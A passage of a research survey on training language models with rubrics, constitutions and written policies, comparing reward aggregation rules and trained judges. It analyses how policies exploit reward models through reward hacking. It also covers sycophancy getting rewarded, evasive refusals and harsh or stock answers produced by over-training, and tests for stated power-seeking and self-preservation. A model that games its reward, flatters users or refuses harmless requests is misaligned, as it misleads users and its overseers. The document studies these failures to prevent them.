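In *AdvancedIF*, the model trained with an all-or-nothing reward scored 58.1 on instruction following, compared with 53.6 when the reward was the fraction of criteria met and 55.7 when it was an equal mix of the two. Part of the advantage may come from the all-or-nothing reward matching the benchmarks, which also reward complete success.

Other strict rules did worse than weighted sums. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried one rule that let hard requirements veto an answer and another that emphasized the lowest-scoring criterion. With a 30-billion-parameter policy, both rules averaged about 61 over six benchmarks, while two weighted sums averaged 65.5 and 66.4.

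A middle course is to discount credit only where one criterion depends on another. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, give the example of an answer that earns points for using evidence although its facts are wrong. Their method, GEAR, has a model map such dependencies for each rubric before training. If the judge's score for a criterion is $p$, and its prerequisite holds with estimated probability $q$, the discounted score is

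$$\hat{q} = p\,\bigl(q + (1-q)\,\lambda\bigr)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of credit that remains when the prerequisite fails, set to 0.2 for a strong dependency and 0.6 for a weak one. With $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.3$ and a strong dependency, the score drops to 0.9 × 0.44 ≈ 0.40.

Qwen2.5-7B trained with this rule scored 62.9 on 500 HealthBench prompts, averaged over three seeds. The plain sum scored 56.7, and a hard rule that removed all credit when a prerequisite failed scored 54.6. The hard rule probably did worst because one mistaken verdict on a prerequisite can remove all the credit that depends on it. Strict rules seem to work better for short lists of real requirements than for long rubrics full of optional facts.

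### Changing the weights during training

*Focal Reward* keeps the sum but moves weight towards criteria that the policy still fails. For each group of answers, it estimates how fully the best answers already satisfy criterion $k$, a number $P_k$ from 0 to 1, and sets

$$w_k^{\text{new}} \propto w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^{\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $\gamma = 2$. If $P_k$ is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 for three equally weighted criteria, the factors are about 0.01, 0.01 and 0.64, so the third criterion receives 97% of the weight.

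Huang and colleagues report that three policies gained an average of 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed rule. On general prompts, their 7-billion-parameter policy's answers grew to 2.3 times their original length, compared with 2.9 times under fixed weights.

But a criterion can also remain unmet because it is wrong. For example, a criterion that requires a precise number the evidence can't support would gain weight as long as the policy answers honestly. The benchmarks might not show the loss of appropriateness, because the ordinary HealthBench score also rises under a plain sum.

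*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from educational testing. It treats each criterion as an exam question and an answer's quality $z$ as the test-taker's ability. The probability that the answer meets criterion $k$ is $\Phi(a_k(z - b_k))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $b_k$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_k$ is how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts, given a prior centered on zero.

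Two answers with equal points can now receive different rewards, but meeting an extra criterion always raises the reward, so a policy can still make up for failing some criteria by meeting others. The method also assumes that all criteria reflect a single quality. The medical results cast doubt on this, because coverage rose while appropriateness fell. Compared with a weighted sum, the share of criteria met rose by 1.7 points for one 4B policy but changed by −0.2 and +0.1 points for two others, with one training run each. Answers became shorter for all three policies.

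Criteria with equal weights can still affect the combined score unequally, because some judges return a continuous score for each criterion, based on how confident they are that it holds. If meeting one criterion raises its score by 10 and meeting either of two others raises theirs by 4, an answer that meets only the first beats one that meets only the other two. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tried to fix this by rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same average effect. For one judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because the rescaling also magnified noise.

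Fan and colleagues got better rankings by capping how much any single criterion could separate two answers. But they define the correct ranking by the number of criteria met, so their method makes a sum more accurate without addressing whether the verdicts should be summed.

### Were incomplete criteria the cause?

Mahmoud and colleagues attributed the damage that remained under a strong judge to criteria that reward answers for including things and rarely penalize them for faults. They trained only with a weighted sum, so their results can't show whether the damage came from missing criteria or from compensation, where points on some criteria offset failures on others. The experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* come closer to separating the two, because one of them also added a criterion. The added criterion, which carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, was that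 the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

| Change to the reward | Appropriateness | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 32% |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 38% |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 38% |
| Weighted sum with the added criterion | 34.2 | 29% |
| ProRubric with the added criterion | 43.1 | 61% |

Adding one criterion to the plain sum helped almost as much as grouping did, which contradicts the paper's claim that the criteria are not to blame. The paper gives this result little weight because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, but filling a gap in a rubric means adding such a criterion. Combining ProRubric with the added criterion gives nearly the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they mostly fix different problems.

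Judge error probably also contributed. The share of the physicians' positive criteria that Doubao-lite credited but DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected rose from 27.5% on the untrained policy's answers to 44–46% on the answers of policies trained with the weighted sum. The researchers did not repeat the training with a stronger judge, so lenient verdicts may have caused part of the loss they attribute to the sum.

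A weighted sum does not always cause this harm. The researchers also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing, and scored the policies in all four domains on a common set of appropriateness criteria. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The harm from compensation depends on the task and on which behaviors earn reward easily under the criteria. The four domains differ in both, so comparing them can't separate the two influences.

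## What does training on constitutions and written policies show?

The medical rubrics in the preceding experiments contained dozens of narrow requirements for each prompt. A constitution may consist of a few broad principles, so the judge has to work out what they require in each case. A policy might therefore exploit the judge when the principles are broad, and exploit omissions when the criteria are detailed. Developers have trained models on written principles since 2022, so there is a longer record for testing this idea. However, the early experiments were meant to make models safer, not to find out which part of the reward a policy exploits, and they used models that are now obsolete.

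### A learned score between the judge and the policy

In Constitutional AI, a model's labels replaced human labels for harmfulness. The reinforcement learning stage that Bai and colleagues describe has five steps:

1. People write the principles (16 at this stage). One of them tells the judge to pick the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.
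2. The policy writes two answers to a prompt that tries to provoke harmful behavior. It has already learned from answers that a model revised to follow the principles.
3. The judge reads the prompt, both answers and one randomly drawn principle, and the team records the probability it gives to each answer being the better one.
4. The team trains a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed with 135,296 comparisons in which people chose the more helpful answer.
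5. The policy learns to raise the preference model's score.

In rubric-based training, the judge usually grades the policy's answers throughout the run. Here, the judge finishes its work before reinforcement learning starts, and the policy trains against a learned imitation of its choices. The preference model is thus a third component that can be wrong. If all the scores were on one scale, the excess reward would have three parts:

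$$R_{\text{PM}} - Q = (R_{\text{PM}} - R_{\text{judge}}) + (R_{\text{judge}} - R_{\text{correct}}) + (R_{\text{correct}} - Q)$$

$R_{\text{PM}}$ is the preference model's score, and $R_{\text{judge}}$ is the score the judge itself would give the answer. The last two brackets are the judge error and the criteria gap. The first bracket can grow even with a perfect judge and perfect principles, because training moves the policy towards answers unlike any that the judge compared. Gao and colleagues measured this over-optimization of a learned score.

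A developer could test which part of the reward a policy exploits by showing the judge answers from early and late in training, under the original principles. If the judge rejects the late answers but the preference model favors them, the policy is exploiting the preference model. If both favor the late answers, it is exploiting the judge or the principles. Bai and colleagues identified over-training by its effects on the answers, which doesn't distinguish between these cases.

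### Harsh answers, stock phrases and what reduced them

Policies trained for too long gave some overly harsh answers to hostile prompts and many that contained stock reassurance. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy rejected the idea and then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

Bai and colleagues describe four choices that seemed to help:

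| Remedy | What it changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Reword principles to discourage over-reactive or accusatory answers | Principles | Better behavior |
| Draw one of 16 principles at random for each comparison | Principles | More robust preference model |
| Use the judge's probabilities as labels instead of 0 or 1 | Labels | Much better results |
| Limit the probabilities to 40–60% when the judge reasons first | Labels | Better than a 20–80% limit, and fewer extreme answers |

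The team calls the improvements qualitative, so it's unclear how much each remedy contributed. None of the four remedies replaced the judge, and a better judge might also have helped.

The first remedy suggests that the harshness came partly from a gap in the criteria. A judge that must pick the less harmful of two replies to a racist question can reasonably pick the harsher one, unless a principle also counts accusing the user as a fault. Drawing one of the 16 principles at random for each label limits the damage from a badly worded principle to about one label in 16. It helps less with a fault that many principles share, and many of these 16 were similar.

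The label remedies work differently. A preference model of this kind treats the probability that answer A is better as a function of the difference between the two scores. If the label is $p$, the model learns to aim for a difference of

$$s_A - s_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A label of 0.99 corresponds to a reward difference of 4.6 between the two responses, while 0.8 corresponds to 1.4 and 0.6 to only 0.4. A judge that reasons before choosing nearly always commits to one answer, so its raw labels imply large differences even when the choice was close. Limiting the labels keeps the same winner but shrinks its reward advantage, which reduces the pressure on the policy without fixing the principles or the judge.

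Limiting the range of the labels might help less under GRPO. If nearly all the labels start close to 0 or 1, the limit shrinks most score differences by a similar factor, and group normalization cancels that change.

### One principle instead of sixteen

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) examined how much detail the judge needs by comparing two preference models with 175 billion parameters. For one, they wrote four principles against each of five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, risk-seeking, and insistence on a self-identity. For the other, they gave the judge only the general instruction to choose what was best for humanity.

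Both models were tested on multiple-choice questions, such as whether the assistant would say it ought to shape politics and the economy to serve its own goals. The model trained on the general principle was slightly worse than the other at rejecting the risky answers. It was better at detecting ordinary harmfulness than a preference model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

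Kundu and colleagues then used the general preference model to train a policy. Crowdworkers found this policy almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with the original Constitutional AI method, and it expressed much less desire for power. Leaving the interpretation to the judge therefore caused no obvious problems in this run. But a policy can learn to choose the right option in a question about power without acting differently. The experiment also did not separate judge errors from preference model errors.

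Both preference models needed to be large to recognize many of the traits, but only the short constitution requires the judge to decide what "best for humanity" means. Kundu and colleagues warn that this "offloads important normative questions to an opaque AI model". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the model fills in the meaning from its training data, which may favor the perspectives most common there, and that developers may not notice before they release the model.

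Later work shows that applying a broad principle is difficult for small open models. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) found that small models could detect harm in a standard safety test but varied widely in how well they critiqued their own answers, with Llama-based models doing best. A developer who checks only whether a model recognizes harm could therefore overestimate how well it judges open-ended answers.

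In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the Constitutional AI process with Llama 3-8B. The rate of successful attacks fell by 40.8%, but helpfulness also fell by 9.8%, and the final model showed clear signs of collapse. Zhang suggests that the small model's own outputs were too poor to learn from. The last stage used direct preference optimization, which has no separate preference model, so exploiting one can't have caused the collapse. The result is better evidence of the risk in small models generating their own training data than of reward hacking.

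A longer constitution isn't necessarily more detailed. Additional principles reduce the judge's freedom only if they settle cases that the others leave open. *C3AI* (2025) selected 15 of 58 Anthropic principles for training, and four of those 15 still concerned cultural sensitivity. Bai and colleagues had already found that adding principles didn't significantly change how harmless the revised answers were, although they expected it to make the answers more varied.

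### Rules with fitted weights

OpenAI's approach in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) was much more specific. The researchers started from the kind of instructions they would give human raters. When the model should refuse a request, for example, a short apology with a statement of inability gets 7 out of 7, each undesirable quality lowers the score by a point, and disallowed content gets the lowest score.

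People turn such rules into propositions about an answer, and a language model judges whether each proposition is true. The verdicts, $\phi_i$, feed into a small safety reward, which the researchers add to the score of a reward model trained only for helpfulness. In its simplest form, the total is

$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The researchers fit the weights $w_i$ so that the total ranks example answers as the rules require. Suppose the fitted weights are −1 for a judgmental tone and −3 for disallowed content. For a request that the model should refuse, the invented scores below come out in the right order:

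| Answer | Helpful-only score | Judgmental | Disallowed content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 0.5 | no | no | 0.5 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.8 | yes | no | −0.2 |
| Full compliance | 2.0 | no | yes | −1.0 |

Fitting the weights makes the penalty for disallowed content large enough to outweigh its helpfulness score, which hand-set weights don't guarantee. However, the fitted weights are only right for answers like the examples. If a policy learns to write disallowed answers with a helpful-only score of 4, the total is 1.0 and complying again scores higher than refusing, even though every proposition was judged correctly.

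The design also treats omissions differently from an ordinary rubric. If a refusal gives a wrong telephone number for a crisis line and no proposition covers this, the helpfulness model may still lower the score. That model learned its criteria implicitly and still scores qualities the written rules don't cover, so a policy can exploit its score there.

Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced another design, deliberative alignment, in 2024. A model with the relevant safety policy in its prompt writes answers, along with reasoning that refers to the policy. A judge with access to the policy filters these examples, and the model being trained learns from them without the policy in its prompt. During reinforcement learning, the judge uses the policy to score the model's answers, but doesn't see its reasoning.

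| Design | What people write | How the judge applies it | What the policy optimizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Broad principles | Compares two answers under one principle | A preference model trained on the choices and on human helpfulness labels |
| Rule-Based Rewards | Specific propositions and rankings | Gives a verdict on each proposition | A fitted sum of verdicts plus a helpfulness score |
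| Deliberative alignment | A detailed safety policy | Scores the answer with the policy in view | The judge's score, for safety prompts |

Deliberative alignment removes the preference model between the judge and the policy on safety prompts, so the policy can exploit the judge's mistakes directly. The policy also learns the rules its reward is based on, whereas a policy in rubric-based training usually doesn't see the rubric. This should help it apply the rules to new requests, but it could also make gaps in them easier to find.

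Some failures after such training have causes other than the reward. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior to the base model that developers start from.

### Three models read the same constitution

The most useful recent follow-up, *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026), examines what a model actually rewards when it applies a constitution. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, each with a definition, a scoring scale and the passage it came from. About 60% of the criteria concerned being helpful or avoiding harm.

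The team then had three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, score candidate answers on 89 of the criteria that mattered for the test prompts. Separately, each model ranked the same answers with guidance from the constitution. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of the scores to predict each model's rankings, so the weights indicate what the model favored in practice.

Under the constitution, Claude should avoid sycophancy, such as praising a poem because its author likes it. But sycophancy had a positive weight in Gemma's rankings, a near-zero weight in Qwen's, and a negative weight in GPT-OSS's. A developer who used Gemma to apply the constitution could therefore have rewarded sycophancy.

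A fitted weight is only indirect evidence of how a model read the text. If sycophantic answers also tended to be warm or clear, the weight on sycophancy could reflect the appeal of those qualities. The three models may also have differed partly because each worked with its own candidate answers. Even so, if the weight on sycophancy is positive for any reason, training on the fitted formula rewards sycophancy.

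Because sycophancy had its own criterion, the team could see the problem and change the weight. They used the new formula to pick the best candidate answer for each prompt and fine-tuned the models on those answers. They then had the models rate the same texts after a user claimed to like or dislike them. With a stronger penalty, the ratings depended much less on the user's opinion, even for kinds of text not in the training data.

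Some sycophancy remained, partly because of grading errors. When the judge misses the sycophancy in an answer, a larger penalty increases that answer's advantage over answers where the judge noticed it. The detailed criteria made the wrong incentive visible, but the judge still had to apply them accurately.

In another experiment, leaving information out of the criteria helped keep a bias out of the reward. The researchers planted gender stereotypes in preference labels for job recommendations. Ordinary reward models learned the stereotypes and passed them on to the policies. The rubric-based reward largely did not, because a reward can learn a bias in the labels only through features it can represent. Its discrimination criterion recorded whether people were treated unequally but not which gender benefited.

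Gaebler and colleagues warn that any behavior missing from the rubric is outside direct control, and that a policy may shift towards it under pressure. They did not test this, because they selected from fixed sets of answers instead of using reinforcement learning. Their experiments show that a judge can misapply a constitution, but not how much a policy would exploit the mistake.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

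Anthropic published the current version of its constitution in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process" and generally favor good judgment over strict rules. They worry, for example, that if Claude followed a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even where this doesn't help, it could learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

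Per-prompt scores can miss this kind of criteria gap. The policy earns its reward by actually following the rule, and the damage appears in conversations where the rule never applied.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes how Claude uses the document to produce training data, including conversations, answers that fit its values and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic can use all of these to train later versions. Claude therefore does at least some of the judging, but the description leaves out most of what is needed to study reward hacking. It doesn't specify which version ranks the answers, how much of the constitution that version is given, how often its rankings match careful human ones, or whether the rankings train a preference model, as they did in 2022.

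OpenAI's equivalent document is its *Model Spec* (2025), which states that the company is training its models to align with the document's principles. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and not a complete account of training. OpenAI intends the Spec mainly for human readers, while Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude.

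In the March post, OpenAI also argues against relying on a short goal such as "be helpful and safe", because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make. With only that goal, the model would make all the decisions and people would have nothing specific to debate. Kundu and colleagues have a similar worry about the general principle.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives more room to judgment. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to act well where instructions run out. It organized the guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and retired most of the detailed rules on style. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI has been exploring new ways to teach these values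 in training and will share results later. The company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that OpenAI still relies on principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasizes character. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. If OpenAI gives these examples to a judge, they will be of little help there too, because an example that every judge would get right doesn't narrow the possible readings of a principle.

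*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents test scenarios that OpenAI published to measure how well models follow its Model Spec. The tests can reveal that a model breaks or misreads a rule, but not what the Spec leaves out, because the scenarios come from the Spec itself.

The March post lists several reasons why models depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind the text, teach the wrong behavior by accident or miss rare situations, and a model may give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons. OpenAI says deliberative alignment helps but is not a complete solution. But the post doesn't describe the judges that supply reward, so an outsider who sees a model flatter a user can't tell whether a judge rewarded flattery, a preference model learned to favor it or the written guidance didn't rule it out.

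### Does breadth decide what the policy exploits?

At the extremes, how specific the criteria are determines by definition whether a failure is attributed to the judge or to the criteria and aggregation rule. If the only principle is to give the answer people really want, a correct verdict is the same as quality, so $R_{\text{correct}} = Q$. There is then no criteria gap, and every failure of the judge's score is a judge error. If each criterion is as exact as "contains the word *limewater*", any competent judge applies it correctly, and every failure comes from the criteria or the aggregation rule. Making criteria more specific can therefore reclassify a failure without improving the policy's answers.

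Most constitutions and rubrics lie between these extremes, and the evidence on them supports only part of the hypothesis. Broad principles do leave more to the judge. Small models that recognized harm varied in how well they applied principles to their own answers, and three models with the same constitution each apparently weighted sycophancy differently.

But policies also exploit omissions in broad instructions. Before Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless of two responses. The resulting policies often gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". The workers had followed the instruction correctly, since a refusal to answer is harmless, but the instruction didn't include evasion as a fault. Bai and colleagues later told the workers in their comparison tests to prefer thoughtful answers over evasive ones when both were equally harmless.

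Detailed criteria don't remove the need for a good judge. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics contained many specific criteria, yet policies still exploited GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, far more than they exploited GPT-OSS-120B's. The quality of the judge seems to have mattered at least as much as the level of detail in the criteria.

Breadth therefore affects how much the judge has to decide, but it doesn't reliably predict what a policy will exploit. That also depends on which undeserved rewards the policy encounters often enough to learn from, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiments with loopholes in mathematics. A policy can easily give harsh answers or stock reassurance to almost any hostile prompt, whether the reward for them comes from a principle, a judge or a preference model.

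A direct test would train the same policy separately on one general principle, a full constitution and per-prompt rubrics, with the same judge each time and no preference model between the judge and the policy. People would then have to check the judge's verdicts and the policy's answers. The general principle would be the hardest to study, because careful readers may disagree about what is best for humanity in a particular case. Where they disagree, the judge's error can't be measured, because there is no correct verdict to compare with.

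## Should the criteria writer, the judge or both be trained?

Most of the writers and judges described so far are general-purpose models that follow a prompt. A developer can also train one or both before the policy starts learning. Developers usually train them on preference data and measure the result by preference accuracy, which is how often the reward ranks the preferred answer in a pair higher.

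Training clearly raises preference accuracy, but it is much less clear that it makes a reward harder to exploit. Preference accuracy is measured on fixed pairs of answers that nobody wrote to score well with the judge, whereas a policy under reinforcement learning keeps moving towards whatever the judge rewards. A robust reward still tracks quality on the answers that such a policy writes. Testing this requires training a policy for long enough and examining its output, which few of the projects below did.

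### Training the writer against a frozen judge

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, measured what a writer gains and loses when it trains on preferences. Their system from October 2026, ReVeR, has a writer and a judge with 4 billion parameters each. The writer sees only the prompt. It lists hard rules, which an answer either meets or fails, and principles, which the judge grades from 0 to 100. The judge scores each answer separately and can run a short program, for example to count words. If an answer meets $h$ hard rules and averages $\bar{s}$ points on the principles, its total is

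$$S = h + \frac{\bar{s}}{101}$$

The second term is always below 1, so principles only decide between answers that meet the same number of hard rules.

The writer and the judge first learn by imitating a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Liu and Wang then freeze the judge and train the writer with GRPO on 7,118 labeled pairs. A rubric $R$ earns

$$r(R) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S(y^+; R) > S(y^-; R) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

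where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. A tie earns nothing.

Liu and Wang warn that this objective rewards telling two given answers apart, which is a different target from fidelity to the task. Suppose a prompt asks for a product description in Spanish that states the price. Both answers in the pair comply, but the preferred one is livelier. Here are the scores under two invented rubrics:

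| Rubric | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Writer's reward | A lively answer in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rules: is in Spanish; states the price | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Principle: is engaging | 0.79 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.79 |

The first rubric is more faithful, but the writer gets no reward for it. A rubric with both rules and the principle would also earn the reward, so training doesn't force the writer to drop the rules, but it gives no credit for a rule that both answers already satisfy. The developer will need that rule if a policy later starts slipping into English.

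Something similar happened in ReVeR. Liu and Wang compared the writer's rubrics with expert-written ones from RubricBench, using a model to decide which criteria matched. The F1 score below combines the share of expert criteria that a rubric covers with the share of its own criteria that match an expert's.

| Measure | Before writer training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy, average of 11 test sets | 68.1% | 69.1% |
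| Match with experts, chat (F1) | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| Match with experts, instruction following (F1) | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Hard rules as a share of criteria, chat | 48.2% | 37.8% |
| Hard rules as a share of criteria, instruction following | 66.1% | 52.5% |
| Tied pairs, instruction following | 4.1% | 1.4% |

Many of the expert criteria that disappeared were explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish or using the five-line form of a limerick. Vaguer language took their place. On chat prompts, the word "engaging" appeared in 2.2% of criteria, up from 0.2%, while "explicitly" fell from 4.8% to 1.6%. The reward favors criteria that break ties, as graded principles do.

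Some of the drop in F1 may come from the matching model. After training, the writer added more examples in parentheses, and criteria with examples matched less often even when they stayed on topic. The shift away from hard rules doesn't depend on the matching model, though.

The loss of fidelity did little visible harm to policies. With GRPO, a policy averaged 57.4 over several benchmarks when it learned from the trained writer's rubrics and 56.6 when it learned from the earlier writer's. With direct preference optimization (DPO), the trained writer's rubrics led to a slightly lower average, 57.4 against 57.9. On MulDimIF, a test of explicit constraints, they led to lower scores with both methods, by 3.1 points with GRPO and 2.2 with DPO. Hard rules missing from the rubrics could explain this, but each figure comes from a single training run.

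A developer could also reward the writer for something besides ranking. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses a reward that combines agreement with preferences, a format check and a separate model's rating of each rubric's logic, coverage and relevance. A rating for coverage might have kept the Spanish rule in place. Adding this rating also gives the writer a second model to exploit.

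### Copying a reward model

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, train a writer to reproduce the preferences of an existing reward model. Their method, which OpenAI published in March 2026 under the name ARGO, searches for one rubric for a whole domain such as chat. A model proposes rubrics, a frozen judge uses each of them to compare pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning favors the rubrics that bring the judge closest to the reward model. After each round, the method also rewrites the proposing model's prompt with feedback on what worked. The objective is

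$$\min_{R}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{RM}}(y_1 > y_2 \mid x),\; p_{\text{judge}}(y_1 > y_2 \mid x, R)\big)\Big]$$

If the reward model gives the first answer an 80% chance of being better and the judge gives it 50%, the penalty is about 0.19. If the judge gives it 75%, the penalty is below 0.01. The objective doesn't measure quality, so an ideal rubric would reproduce all of the reward model's judgments, including its biases.

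That suits ARGO's purpose, which is to show developers what a reward model has learned. One rubric extracted from a reward model for ordinary users' preferences favored concrete deliverables ("even if minor inaccuracies") and answers that accept the user's premise. For web pages, the extracted rubric put visual layout above working buttons. A developer can read and change such criteria. Using them unedited as a training reward would create a serious criteria gap, because even a perfect judge would reward confident guesses.

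On this population's data, rubrics trained on the reward model's outputs reached about 76% agreement on held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained directly on the users' own labels. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in the labels, which is plausible. But elsewhere in the post, accuracy means agreement with the reward model. If it means that here too, the rubrics trained to copy the reward model have a built-in advantage, and the 12-point gap is weak evidence about which rubrics better describe good answers.

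The rubrics also became less strict during training. Early rubrics for a second population, people with expert knowledge of OpenAI's policies, contained caps. For example, an answer that falsely claimed to have just checked the latest data could score at most 3 overall. Later rubrics dropped most caps and left the weighing to the judge, and agreement rose. Sodhi and colleagues explain that caps are brittle and easy to misapply. ReVeR's writer also dropped hard rules, perhaps partly for the same reason. If few pairs contain an answer that breaks a strict rule, the rule can rarely improve the ranking but can still spoil it when the judge misapplies it. Under reinforcement learning, though, the same cap might stop a policy from making up for a false claim with easy points elsewhere.

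The OpenAI team did not train a policy on ARGO's rubrics. They list that as future work, along with testing whether editing a learned rubric changes a policy's behavior as intended.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) likewise leaves the judge unmodified and optimizes only the text of a general "meta-rubric". On preference benchmarks, it beat several specially trained judges. But its judge had 235 billion parameters, while two of the trained judges had 32 billion and 70 billion, so the result doesn't show that a good meta-rubric can replace training for judges of the same size.

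### Training the writer and judge in turn

A frozen judge limits what a better rubric can achieve, because the judge may misapply it. Rubric-ARM, the method that Xu and colleagues introduced in February 2026, trains both parts towards one goal. The writer $\pi_r$ produces a rubric $r$ from the prompt $x$ alone, and the judge $\pi_j$ reads the rubric and both answers and picks a winner $o$. With $o^*$ for the labeled winner, the shared objective is

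$$\max_{\theta_r,\,\theta_j}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(o = o^*)\big], \qquad r \sim \pi_r(\cdot \mid x), \quad o \sim \pi_j(\cdot \mid x, y_1, y_2, r)$$

If both changed at once, each would be learning from a partner that kept shifting, so the team alternates:

1. Both models, which start from Qwen3-8B, first imitate synthetic rubrics and judgments.
2. The writer is frozen and supplies one rubric per pair, which the team stores and reuses. The judge trains with GRPO and earns reward for picking the labeled winner and for addressing every criterion in the required format.
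3. The judge is frozen and the writer trains. A rubric earns 1 if the judge picks the labeled winner after reading it, and 0 otherwise.
4. The cycle repeats on a new part of the data.

The judge goes first because its updates are less noisy. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge is right given a rubric, and let $u_j$ and $u_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the judge's decision and of the rubric. Xu and colleagues derive the variance of each update:

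$$\text{Var}_{\text{judge}} = p(1-p)\,\lVert u_j\rVert^2$$

$$\text{Var}_{\text{writer}} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\,\lVert u_r\rVert^2\big] + \text{Var}_r\big(p\,u_r\big)$$

With the rubric fixed, the judge's update is noisy only because its own decision is uncertain. The writer's update has that noise too, plus a second term because different rubrics pull the writer in different directions. Their theorem states that the writer's variance is the larger one if

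$$\frac{\lVert u_r\rVert}{\lVert u_j\rVert} > \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-p+C\,p}},$$

where $C$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the writer's expected update varies between rubrics. If $p = 0.7$ and $C = 0.5$, the right-hand side is 0.68, so the theorem holds even if the writer's gradient is somewhat smaller than the judge's.

The theorem concerns the stability of training and doesn't address resistance to exploitation. Its $p$ is the probability of matching a label on a given pair, and the proof doesn't involve a policy that changes its answers to suit the judge. The theorem also doesn't prove that training the judge first gives a more accurate result. The comparison favors the judge partly because it holds the rubric fixed, which excludes variation between rubrics from the judge's side.

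Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% over ten test sets, compared with 70.1% for Rubric-RM, a similar writer and judge that had only imitated synthetic examples. The experiments also give some support for training the judge first, since starting each cycle with the writer lowered Rubric-ARM's average to 72.4%. About 70% of that drop came from one test of precise instruction following, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. With a majority vote of five judgments, the order made only a 1.3-point difference.

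*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) alternates in the same way, but its judge scores each answer separately, and its writer earns more for concise rubrics without repetition.

A writer trained with one judge may learn what works on that judge in particular. Yang and colleagues, who developed the attack-and-repair method *Rubric Armor*, partly checked this by giving the rubrics of several trained writers to an outside judge, GPT-4.1-mini. Averaged over nine test sets, the rubrics from Rubric-ARM's writer picked the better answer 68.5% of the time, those from Rubric-RM's 68.0% and those from *RUBRIC-ARROW*'s 63.9%. All three scored below the 70.1% that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a larger model, reached with a simple prompt. The trained writers did better than Gemini on one set of hard chat questions but much worse on safety, where Rubric-ARM's writer scored 74.1% and Gemini 89.9%.

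Yang and colleagues conclude that the trained writers don't transfer well to new domains. The writers' smaller size or the unfamiliar judge could also explain the result. Rubric-ARM's advantage over Rubric-RM was only half a point with the outside judge, down from 4.7 points, so most of the original advantage may have come from the better judge or from the writer and judge adapting to each other. The test sets differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

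### Letting the judge reject criteria

A judge that follows every rubric will also follow bad ones. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested how much harm this does. They trained two 8-billion-parameter judges to reason before choosing between two answers, then collected 300 difficult pairs of answers for which a model had written at least one good rubric and one poor one. GPT-5 rated the rubrics from 1 to 5, where 4 or 5 was good and 1 or 2 was poor.

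| Rubric shown to the judge | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, Tulu3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Chosen at random | 62.4% | 48.3% |
| Good | 74.7% | 58.5% |
| Poor | 49.3% | 39.6% |

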